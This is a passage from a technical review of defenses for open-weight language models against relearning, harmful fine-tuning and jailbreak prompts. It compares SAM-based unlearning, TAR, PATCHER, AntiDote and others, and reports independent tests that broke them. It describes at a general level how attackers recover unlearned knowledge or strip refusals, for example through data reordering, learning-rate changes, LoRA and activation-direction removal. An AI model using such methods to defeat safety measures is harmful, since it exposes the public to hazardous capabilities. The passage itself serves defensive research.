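Earlier proofs explained SAM's better generalization in ordinary training by showing that it memorizes less noise. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* finds in its theoretical analysis that SAM loses this property when it fits the forget set.

### Adversarial prompts

Fan and colleagues also attacked their models with adversarial prompts. Smoothed unlearning resisted these jailbreaks better than plain NPO, even though its training perturbed only the weights and never the inputs. In a single linear layer, a change to the input can have the same effect on the output as a change to the weights, so training a model to keep knowledge hidden under small weight changes may also help keep it hidden under adversarial prompts.

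The outputs suggest that part of the effect may come from the model producing nonsense on unusual prompts. In one published example, the model unlearned through NPO with SAM responded to an adversarial prompt with "n n n n n". This counts as a successful defense because it reveals nothing dangerous, even if the model would respond the same way to any unusual prompt. A useful control would attach the adversarial text to harmless questions and check whether the model still answers them.

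Fang and colleagues' tests with adversarial prompts had mixed results. SARE's captions had far fewer hallucinations than EFUF's, and the prompts barely affected SARE's captions on mPLUG-Owl. But under the same attack, SARE scored slightly lower than EFUF on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture (67.7 against 68.5 on LLaVA and 71.6 against 74.0 on mPLUG-Owl).

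Yan and colleagues' own method, PRISM, addresses jailbreaks separately instead of relying on a side effect of SAM. It trains a small classifier (a probe) to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the vectors at one layer, and hardens the probe with FGSM-style changes to those vectors. The model then learns to produce vectors for the forget text that the probe confidently labels harmless, while a SAM perturbation flattens the combined forget loss. PRISM beat the methods Yan and colleagues compared it with under several attacks on WMDP and MUSE. Their explanation is awkward, though, because they say jailbreaks succeed by moving harmful prompts towards the harmless region, and PRISM deliberately moves the forget text there. The protection may come mostly from the part of the loss that makes the forget text less likely.

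An attacker who can edit a model's internal vectors may also be able to recover unlearned knowledge without changing the weights. The survey on cyber defense describes an attack that removes certain directions from the vectors passing between layers. The attack raised an unlearned model's score on the WMDP biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The facts had evidently stayed in the model, and unlearning had only blocked access to them.

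### What the simulated attack leaves out

The assumption that relearning exactly reverses the forget loss holds for gradient ascent but only partly for NPO. An attacker normally minimizes the plain prediction loss. For a single text, the gradient of that loss points exactly opposite to NPO's, so SAM's simulated step moves in the same direction as the attacker's. With several texts, NPO weights the least-forgotten ones most heavily, while the attacker's loss doesn't weight them this way.

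The attacker's gradient can also be much longer than NPO's, about 500 times as long when NPO's multiplier is 0.002. The forget loss can therefore be nearly flat where the attacker's loss is steep. SAM always scales its step to length ρ, so the small gradient doesn't weaken the simulated attack. But once no step of that length makes the text likely again, the gradient at the perturbed weights is also close to zero, and training stops adding protection against attacks that move the weights farther.

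An attacker may also use entirely different data. In principle this shouldn't matter for small changes to the weights, because to first order no step of length ρ can raise F by more than ρ‖g‖, whichever data produced it.

The length limit is harder to justify. By the earlier estimate for Booster, one step of full-parameter fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model can be up to about 0.84 long (0.00001 × √7,000,000,000), or 17 times SAM's default ρ for image classifiers. The comparison is rough because the networks are such different sizes, but any resistance beyond ρ depends on the loss staying smooth further out, which the objective doesn't enforce.

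### Distance from the original weights

There is also an upper limit on what flatness can achieve. Yan and colleagues define the relearning margin as the smallest weight change that restores the unwanted behavior. Returning to the original weights restores it completely, so the margin can't exceed the distance between the unlearned model and the original. If unlearning barely changes the weights, the margin is small no matter how flat the loss is.

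Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that this distance predicts resistance to relearning. They used small image classifiers because retraining one from scratch without the forget set takes little compute and gives an exact standard for comparison. With language models, it is often unclear whether an attack has revived old knowledge or taught the model something new.

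Siddiqui and colleagues tested unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 500 unusual airplane pictures as the data to forget. A network trained without these pictures classified just under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods lowered accuracy to about that level. The networks were then fine-tuned for 10 epochs on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for the weakest methods, even though the fine-tuning used none of those pictures. It did not rise for the network trained without them. The recovery was somewhat smaller when new images replaced the retain set, so fine-tuning on familiar training data seems to help restore what was forgotten.

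The methods that failed had moved the weights only a short way, less than the methods that resisted relearning better. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried increasing the distance directly. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the network by training on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network by about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66. Weight Dist Reg adds a term to the training objective that rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than the existing methods. A third method, which creates a region of high loss halfway between the old and new weights, helped less. TAR added no resistance in this setting.

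The methods that were hardest to reverse also had the lowest test accuracy. Distance in weight space can't cause resistance alone, because the two rescaled networks in the earlier objection to sharpness, with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), are about 9 apart but compute the same function. Distance is informative when ordinary training produces it, but a developer could increase it without removing any knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues did not include SAM in their comparison, so how flatness and distance would jointly affect resistance remains an open question.

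*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a similar intervention for another reason. It repeatedly blends the model's weights with freshly drawn random ones, which combines weight decay with noise. This is meant to raise the condition number, the ratio between the most and least a matrix can stretch a vector, because gradient descent tends to be slow when this ratio is large. Enough blending would return the model to a random starting point, so the amount must be chosen to balance slower relearning against lost ability.

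### Which internal directions relearning restores

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the fragility of unlearning to the model's internal vectors rather than the shape of the loss. They collected these vectors from Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the vectors along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor directions survived relearning much better.

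A simplified, linear model of training gives the share of the change that T relearning steps reverse:

$$\text{recovery}\approx 1-e^{-c\sigma^2T}$$

Here σ² is the variance along a direction and c is a constant. Suppose 10 steps reverse 90% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same 10 steps reverse only 2%, and reaching 90% takes 1,000 steps. By this formula alone, making the change along minor directions would only delay the attacker. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that updates along minor directions mostly cancel out across a batch, so even long training can't reliably reverse the change.

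Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the vectors before computing the forget loss. They tested it with a stricter attack than usual. The model unlearns all the facts in the forget set, the attacker fine-tunes on 80% of them, and the test covers only the other 20%. A rise in the score is then unlikely to come from facts that the attack itself taught. On the cybersecurity questions from WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6%, some of the results were:

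| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

RMU pushes the internal vectors for text the model should forget towards a random target, and MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from the gradient instead of the loss. MCU helped only slightly on its own, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement in the last row. The results still support the proposed mechanism, since MCU and CIR both avoid the dominant directions. The best combination kept almost all of the original model's 65.1% score on MMLU.

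Xiao and colleagues also combined SAM with existing unlearning losses and found its gains limited and inconsistent. They argue that SAM still separates the forget text from other text mainly along the dominant directions, where relearning works fastest.

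## TAR and PATCHER: training against many-step simulated attacks

SAM prepares an unlearned model for one short step of relearning, and Booster prepares a refusing model for one short step of harmful training. Real attacks take hundreds or thousands of steps, so TAR and PATCHER simulate longer attacks during alignment: 64 steps for TAR and 300 for PATCHER. TAR kept scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance through most 500-step attacks, but lowered the model's general ability. In the PATCHER experiments, attack success on one benchmark fell from 56.0% to 18.2%. Both methods did worse against attacks unlike the ones simulated in training.

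### Why one long step is a poor substitute for many short ones

Image classifiers had the same problem in 2017. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images altered by one large FGSM step, and those networks had no resistance to PGD, which takes many small steps.

The earlier two-weight example, with a gradient of (3, 4) and a second derivative of 20 along the first weight only, shows how this can happen with weights. Suppose an attacker takes 50 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. The first weight soon reaches the bottom of its curve, after which only the second weight moves. The total change is about (−0.15, −2), and the harmful loss falls by 8.2. A single step of the same length in the starting direction overshoots along the first weight and raises the harmful loss by 4.5. Lengthening a one-step simulation can therefore train the model against an attack that wouldn't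 work, which may partly explain why Booster did so badly with a large α.

*MetaDefense* (2025) compares defenses after 20, 50 and 100 epochs of fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on news articles, with a prompt attack added at test time. From 20 to 100 epochs, attack success rose from 59.4% to 71.2% with Booster, from 53.7% to 69.2% with Vaccine, and from 41.4% to 74.3% with SFT. Neither defense was helping at 20 epochs, since attack success was lower with SFT, so these results are only weak evidence that long fine-tuning weakens an effective defense.

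Simulating a longer attack doesn't solve the problem either. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the attacker chooses a training budget after the defender has fixed the defense. To be useful, the defense has to work against attacks longer than the simulated ones.

### TAR: an attack inside every training step

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. In a talk of the same title, Mazeika (2024), one of the project's leaders, described the method as adversarial training in which the adversary optimizes the parameters instead of the inputs.

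TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. It then solves

$$\min_w\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(w))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

Here attack(w) stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run that starts at w. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low if the safeguard still works at those weights. Each update has an inner attack and an outer step:

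1. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, usually on harmful or hazardous data. The dataset and learning rate vary from one attack to the next.
2. At every fourth step or so, compute the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights, on examples that the attack doesn't train on.
3. Compute the gradient of L_retain at the original weights. This loss combines the prediction loss on ordinary text with a penalty for changing the model's hidden embeddings on that text.
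4. Discard the copy and update the original weights with both gradients.

An exact gradient would account for how the attacked weights depend on the original weights w. TAR ignores this dependence by writing attack(w) as w + δ and treating δ as a constant, so it can apply the gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to w. SAM makes the same simplification for a single step.

### Entropy instead of a high attacker's loss

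The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. MLAC, an earlier method for small language models, tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the loss rose sharply at the start of each simulated attack but fell again within a few steps, even when they capped it.

For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead maximizes the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-word predictions after the attack. For Llama-3, entropy peaks at ln(128,256) ≈ 11.76, when all 128,256 words and word pieces in its vocabulary are equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of its 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the attacker's loss high throughout the attack, not just at the start.

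A model that should refuse requests has to stay coherent, so maximum entropy would be a poor goal. TAR then uses the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares a safe answer s with a harmful answer h:

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_0(s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi_0(h)}\right]\right)$$

π is the attacked model's probability for an answer, π₀ is that of a fixed reference model, and σ is the logistic function. If β times the bracket is 2, the loss is 0.13. If it is −2, because the attack has made the model favor the harmful answer, the loss is 2.13.

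### TAR's results on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to lose one kind of hazardous knowledge, and tested them on WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. They attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two in 24, mostly by changing all the weights. Each attack took 500 steps, nearly eight times as many as TAR simulated during training. LLMU, in the third column, is the earlier unlearning method that did best after the attacks.

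| Subject | No defense | LLMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no defense | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The biology result is the most impressive, because the undefended model scored highest there. The defense lowers general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points before any attack. A smaller λ_TR preserves more general knowledge but makes the model less resistant to attacks. Reducing it from 4 to 1 in the biology experiment raised general knowledge to 62.5% and the biology score after attacks to 39.9%.

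Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attack used in training from 8 to 64 steps, and each increase kept the attacker's loss high for longer. In one 1,000-step attack on a model trained with 64 steps, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.1% for each correct word.

The kind of attack mattered as well as its length. Early versions of TAR failed against attacks that trained on harmless and hazardous data in sequence. Adding a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulations cut the biology score after two such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can evidently fix a weakness like this if they find it before release. The final version was still less reliable against LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates.

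### Two corrections and a side effect

Outside researchers found that TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software library that overrode their random seeds, so the original tests reused data orders from training. After the fix, resistance was consistent for 500 steps and variable beyond that. They also found that the data meant to preserve general ability contained hazardous text, which had left the model vulnerable to prompts, and they retrained the models without that text. The table shows the corrected results.

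TAR also seems to work partly by making the model deteriorate when it is attacked. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when the hazardous score stayed low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was low too. The effect is clearest in a version without the initial safeguard, whose score on the biology questions fell from 47.3% to 35.5% after the attacks, even though they trained it on hazardous biology.

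As with NPO and SAM, this hinders attackers but also honest users whose data overlaps with the forbidden material. The model could still be trained on unrelated material. Fine-tuning on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But the learning rate in that test was a tenth or less of the rate in most of the attacks, so the test doesn't show how the model would respond to honest training at higher learning rates.

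The results for refusals were much weaker. After five attacks, prompts designed to get past the refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any attack, they succeeded 31.4% of the time with TAR and 14.7% with the original. TAR also lowered the score for ordinary conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A developer using TAR would release a less safe and less useful model to reduce the success rate of these prompts after tampering by about 9 percentage points.

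TAR also takes a lot of compute. The 750 updates in the hazardous-knowledge experiments require 48,000 steps of simulated attack, and Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80 GB processors for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### AntiDote: a network that generates the attack

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes as input the language model's internal vectors as the model processes a harmful prompt, and produces LoRA matrices meant to make the model prefer the harmful answer.

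The two networks train in turn. While the language model stays fixed, the hypernetwork learns to produce more damaging matrices. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed while the language model learns to prefer the safe answer with those matrices added. Like TAR, AntiDote uses a DPO loss for this adversarial training. It preserves general ability with separate losses computed without the adversarial matrices.

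AntiDote generates an attack with one pass through a small network instead of a fine-tuning run, and the defender can differentiate through the whole process. On a 12-billion-parameter model, it took nearly the same time as Booster and used less memory (73.6 GB against 82.5 GB).

However, AntiDote's hypernetwork generates a new weight change for each prompt, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that has to work for every prompt. AntiDote's simulated attack is therefore closer to an attack on individual inputs than TAR's is. Its objective also does not require the generated matrices to resemble the result of actual harmful training.

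Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on data that was 20% harmful. Harmful scores ranged from 5.1% to 9.8% with AntiDote, 8.1% to 13.5% with Booster, 24.1% to 33.0% with TAR and 31.5% to 44.2% with SFT. The paper describes AntiDote's score as consistently the lowest, but on Aya Expanse 8B Booster scored 9.6% and AntiDote 9.8%. Booster also scored lower when the harmless part of the data was math problems, at 6.5% against AntiDote's 8.8%.

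These scores are low, and the advantage over SFT is large on every model. But the conference paper doesn't give the attack's learning rate or number of steps, so its results can't show whether a generated attack prepares a model for long fine-tuning.

### PATCHER: one long attack for a thousand updates

PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, returns to simulated fine-tuning but makes each attack last. It repeats the following loop 15 times:

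1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for T = 300 steps, changing all the weights.
2. Subtract the original weights from the attacked ones and save the difference, δ.
3. Train the original weights for k = 1,000 steps on safe answers to harmful prompts, keeping δ fixed and minimizing

$$\alpha\,f(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,f(\theta),\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

Here f is the alignment loss. Half of the objective trains the model to refuse as released, and the other half trains it to refuse after the saved attack. VAA's objective has the same form, but its perturbation is one short step that raises the loss on safe answers. PATCHER's δ comes from a run of harmful training, with no limit on its length.

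Reusing δ keeps the training time manageable. The loops total 15,000 updates and only 4,500 attack steps, or 0.3 attack steps per update, compared with 64 for TAR. Each update needs two gradients, one at θ and one at θ + δ, so the total is 34,500 gradient computations, 2.3 times as many as SFT. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 1.00 for SFT. Running a new 300-step attack before every update would take about 300 times as long as SFT.

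PATCHER's objective does not include the harmful loss, yet this loss stayed higher for PATCHER than for an SFT model under the same simulated attacks. The safe loss also rose more slowly in later loops, even though each attack used a new random sample of harmful data. The model was therefore learning something more general than how to undo one saved δ.

### What the two propositions say

The PATCHER paper supports this design with two propositions about gradients. A_T(θ) denotes the weights after T attack steps from θ. To reduce f(A_T(θ)) for the eventual attack, the defender needs the gradient of f(A_T(θ)) with respect to θ. PATCHER uses a substitute gradient that takes less compute. The relative error σ is the length of the difference between the two gradients, divided by the length of the gradient the defender needs.

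Proposition 1 concerns the length of the attack. If the real attack takes T_test steps and the simulated one takes T_train, which must not be larger, then

$$\sigma\le\eta\big(M_hT_{\text{test}}+M_fG\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

η is the learning rate. M_h and M_f limit how fast the gradients of the harmful loss and the alignment loss can change as the weights move. G limits how much longer the harmful gradient can be than the alignment gradient between steps T_train and T_test. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack gets longer. The first doesn't, because it comes from treating δ as a constant, and that error remains even when the two attacks have the same length.

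Proposition 2 concerns reuse. If both attacks take T steps and the defender has already used δ for k updates, then

$$\sigma\le B+\eta^2M_hM_fTk+O(\eta^3),\qquad B\approx\eta M_hT$$

B doesn't depend on k, so reuse adds only a small term if the learning rate is small enough. With PATCHER's settings (η = 0.00001 and k = 1,000), this second term is M_f/100 times the first. It is therefore relatively small if M_f is well below 100, but the paper gives no estimate of M_f.

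Both proofs assume that the defender and the attacker run plain gradient descent on the same harmful data at the same learning rate. Real attackers use other data, and both sides normally use optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient. The bounds also hold only in the limit of a small learning rate with a fixed number of steps. Even when all the assumptions hold, lowering the upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily lower the error itself, and a model trained with a more accurate gradient may still fail to refuse unfamiliar requests. The propositions are therefore a reason to try PATCHER, not a proof that it makes attacks less successful.

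### Full-parameter attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. After each method had aligned the model, the attack fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives averages over five runs. The first three columns are for harmful examples from BeaverTails, which also supplied PATCHER's simulated attacks, and the last is for examples from the Toxic-DPO dataset.

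| Method | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | AdvBench, Toxic-DPO attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's headline result is a 67.5% reduction in attack success on AdvBench, from 56.0% with SFT to 18.2%, a difference of 37.8 points. After an attack with Toxic-DPO, the difference on AdvBench shrinks to 4.7 points, less than the standard deviation of SFT's own score (6.2 points). PATCHER did better on the other two benchmarks, with 15.7% against SFT's 25.2% on BeaverTails and 57.3% against 71.1% on HEx-PHI. It also generalized well to a third attack dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where attack success on AdvBench was 37.1% with PATCHER and 70.4% with SFT. Larger models kept much of the benefit,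 but their attack success remained higher. On AdvBench, it fell from 56.2% to 33.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 90.7% to 56.4% for Llama3-8B.

Vaccine, Booster and TAR all did worse than SFT on AdvBench, the opposite of what their own papers report. One reason is probably that Vaccine and Booster were developed in experiments with LoRA. When the PATCHER team attacked through rank-32 LoRA at the same low learning rate, attack success averaged only 1.3% with SFT, 0.4% with Booster and 0.7% with PATCHER. The attack barely changed the model, so even the undefended SFT model resisted it. Low attack success under such a weak LoRA attack is therefore very little evidence that a defense will withstand full-parameter training.

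The other reason may be the baselines, which the PATCHER team trained. They searched for good settings for Vaccine and Booster, but their Booster model later scored 14.6% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give valid answers. TAR got 250 updates on batches of 4, whereas the other methods got 15,000. Its results probably reflect poor initial alignment as much as a failure to resist the attack. The comparison on Llama3-8B is fairer to TAR because it uses the model TAR's developers released. In that comparison, TAR beat SFT on AdvBench (80.8% against 90.7%) and HEx-PHI but lost on BeaverTails.

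### How much the judge matters

The choice of judge makes more difference than the choice between PATCHER and SFT. The PATCHER team had four other language models regrade the answers from the BeaverTails attack. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Judge | SFT | Booster | Vaccine | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 54.9% | 64.3% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 16.9% |
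| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 35.1% | 51.5% | 15.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 27.6% | 41.2% | 11.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 24.5% | 36.1% | 10.2% |

PATCHER comes first with every judge, as the paper emphasizes. But its lead over SFT falls from 30 points with Qwen3-Max to between 3 and 6 points with the others, which is close to the variation between runs. Most of the change is in SFT's score. Qwen3-Max evidently gave the highest harmfulness score to many SFT answers that every other judge rated lower on average.

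A student also labeled 650 answers by hand and agreed with Qwen3-Max on 42 of the 54 AdvBench answers it had marked harmful. That is decent agreement overall, but the paper doesn't break it down by method, so we can't tell whether Qwen3-Max marked too many SFT answers harmful. For now, the safer conclusion is that PATCHER beats SFT by an uncertain margin. Its lead over Booster and Vaccine is more certain, at 14 points or more with every judge.

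### Attack length and reuse

With 50 simulated steps, PATCHER gave no robust protection. Attack success fell quickly as the number of steps rose to 300, and only slightly after that. The paper presents this as support for Proposition 1. But against a 2,000-step attack, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps reduces the mismatch in the bound by only 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700, which is too little to explain such a sharp improvement.

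Counting harmful examples gives a better explanation. Only a fifth of the attacker's data is harmful, so in 2,000 steps with batches of 4, the model trains on about 1,600 harmful examples, including repeats. PATCHER's simulated attacks use only harmful data, so 50 steps cover 200 examples and 300 steps cover 1,200. The longer simulation therefore covers three-quarters as many harmful examples as the real attack. This is consistent with the sharp improvement, but it also means the main test was not much harder than the training.

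When the team ran attacks with more steps on a dataset of fixed size, PATCHER kept its lead over SFT. Its protection weakened when the attacker had more examples. The team suspects that larger datasets produce more varied paths through weight space, which the saved attacks don't cover.

Reuse costs more than the propositions suggest:

| Updates per saved attack | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
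|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Increasing the interval between simulated attacks from 200 to 500 updates made little difference, but increasing it to 1,000, the setting for the main results, raised attack success on all three benchmarks. A developer who can run simulated attacks more often should probably do so.

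PATCHER was faster than Booster (3.32 hours) and TAR (2.50 hours), and used 44 GB of memory, compared with 35 GB for SFT. A parallel version runs the attacks on a separate processor while the defense continues with an older δ. This cut the time to 1.55 hours but raised total memory to 91 GB. With this version, attack success was nearly unchanged on AdvBench, at 19.0%, but rose from 18.1% to 26.1% on BeaverTails.

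### Attacks unlike the simulated ones

PATCHER's simulated attacks all use one optimizer, one learning rate and one loss, and its protection weakened when the real attack differed. At five times the usual learning rate, attack success averaged 64.4% with PATCHER and 79.9% with SFT. PATCHER's advantage disappeared when the attack began with a DPO loss that favored harmful answers over the model's own refusals. In two versions of this test, attack success averaged 44.6% and 42.1% with PATCHER, compared with 46.8% and 40.7% with SFT. The probability of PATCHER's safe answers fell sharply after about 500 steps of this attack, although it had stayed high during ordinary harmful training.

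The team suggests simulating attacks with several learning rates, optimizers and losses, as TAR already does with datasets and learning rates. This would probably help against the attacks on the list, as it did for TAR.

PATCHER also made LoRA less useful for legitimate fine-tuning. Accuracy on the math problems was 29.6% after full-parameter training but 16.6% to 20.0% with LoRA at the same learning rate. A model trained to be less sensitive to changes in its weights may also respond less to the small changes that a customer wants.

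### From weight changes to prompt attacks

The PATCHER team also tested whether training against changes to the weights protects a model from adversarial prompts. They used three attacks on the aligned models, without any harmful fine-tuning. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a harmful answer more likely, ICA puts examples of harmful answers in the prompt, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until it succeeds. These were the success rates on AdvBench:

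| Method | GCG | PAIR | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATCHER | 15.0% | 53.5% | 1.5% |
| Booster | 44.0% | 85.5% | 9.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 47.0% | 55.0% | 6.5% |
| SFT | 53.5% | 95.5% | 12.0% |
| TAR | 67.5% | 100.0% | 40.5% |
| Vaccine | 85.0% | 99.5% | 52.5% |

PATCHER matched or beat latent adversarial training, a method designed for unfamiliar inputs. Some transfer is plausible because weight changes in a single linear layer can match input changes. Simulated harmful training may also push the model towards complying in much the same way as a successful jailbreak prompt. If so, a model that learns to refuse despite this training should also be better at refusing such prompts.

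The other rows show that this transfer doesn't always happen. Vaccine and TAR also train against internal changes, but both were more vulnerable to prompt attacks than SFT. The weak TAR baseline doesn't fully explain this, because in TAR's own experiments, prompt attacks succeeded twice as often on the TAR model before tampering as on the original model. AntiDote, whose weight changes vary with the prompt, did well against most of the prompt attacks in its 52-attack test suite. This fits the earlier point that weight changes match input changes most closely when each input has its own weight change.

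PATCHER's GCG result is also less certain than it looks. The attack had only 50 rounds of search, and a longer search might succeed more often. The evaluation didn't include harmless questions with the adversarial strings added, so PATCHER may simply have made the model more inclined to refuse anything unusual.

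## Independent tests under longer and different fine-tuning

The original tests of TAR and PATCHER used attacks chosen by their designers. Outside testers have mostly found much weaker protection. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, broke TAR and another defense, RepNoise, by rerunning the original attacks with the data in a different order. Two larger studies from 2026 let the attacker search for good settings or train for longer, and nearly every defended model became harmful. Some defenses slow an attack, which is useful to a company that controls the fine-tuning but much less useful once the weights are public.

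### Repeating the original attacks

RepNoise trains a model by pushing its internal vectors for harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues tested this again with the designers' model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the attack data, which the original code always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

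TAR had the same weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed it, had reported that accuracy on hazardous biology questions was near the 25% expected from guessing after two attacks and about 45% after a third. Qi and colleagues reran each attack five times, and the best run always passed 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues thank five members of Qi's team in their paper. They claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the version that Qi's team examined, but only "hundreds of steps" in the published abstract.

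Attacks on both defenses also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' custom training code with a standard library. One attack on TAR had sometimes failed, but with a different learning-rate schedule it recovered most of the biology knowledge every time. The failed attacks had started with enormous gradients and a jump in the loss, which probably damaged the model. TAR's protection therefore seems to rely partly on unstable early training, which an attacker can avoid.

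RepNoise and TAR are both supposed to remove harmful information, but much of it evidently stayed in the models. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to make it answer harmful questions again. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but over 45% when the questions were in Llama-3's chat format and a person or GPT-4o picked out the answer from the model's reply. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

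Averaging the results also hid failures. Of the 28 attacks on the TAR biology model, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset, and only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the defense. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the worst result matters more than the average.

### TamperBench: a search for the best attack

*TamperBench* searched for a strong attack on each model instead of using fixed settings. It covered 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defenses' designers. The nine attacks included fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data, and altering the model's internal vectors while it runs.

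For each combination of model and attack, the software tried 40 settings. It kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score (harmfulness from 0 to 1) among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU general-knowledge test. Without this limit, the search can select a broken model; in one case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

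For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. Among the five defended models, TAR reduced the worst score most, from 0.88 to 0.76, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was only 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Stephen Casper, one of the benchmark's authors, also co-designed latent adversarial training (LAT), so the study isn't fully independent of that defense. LAT did not show even a partial improvement.

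The team also applied its own versions of seven defenses to three models, using settings from the original papers. With Booster and three others, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, but average harmfulness was at least 0.70.

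Some of these failures may come from settings that didn't suit the new models. T-Vaccine barely reduced accuracy in its designers' tests, so its collapse here looks like a result of poorly chosen settings. But settings can't explain every failure, because the TAR model built by TAR's own designers also failed. The search for strong attacks also mattered a great deal. The same toolkit's version of Booster had done much better against the earlier, weaker LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B.

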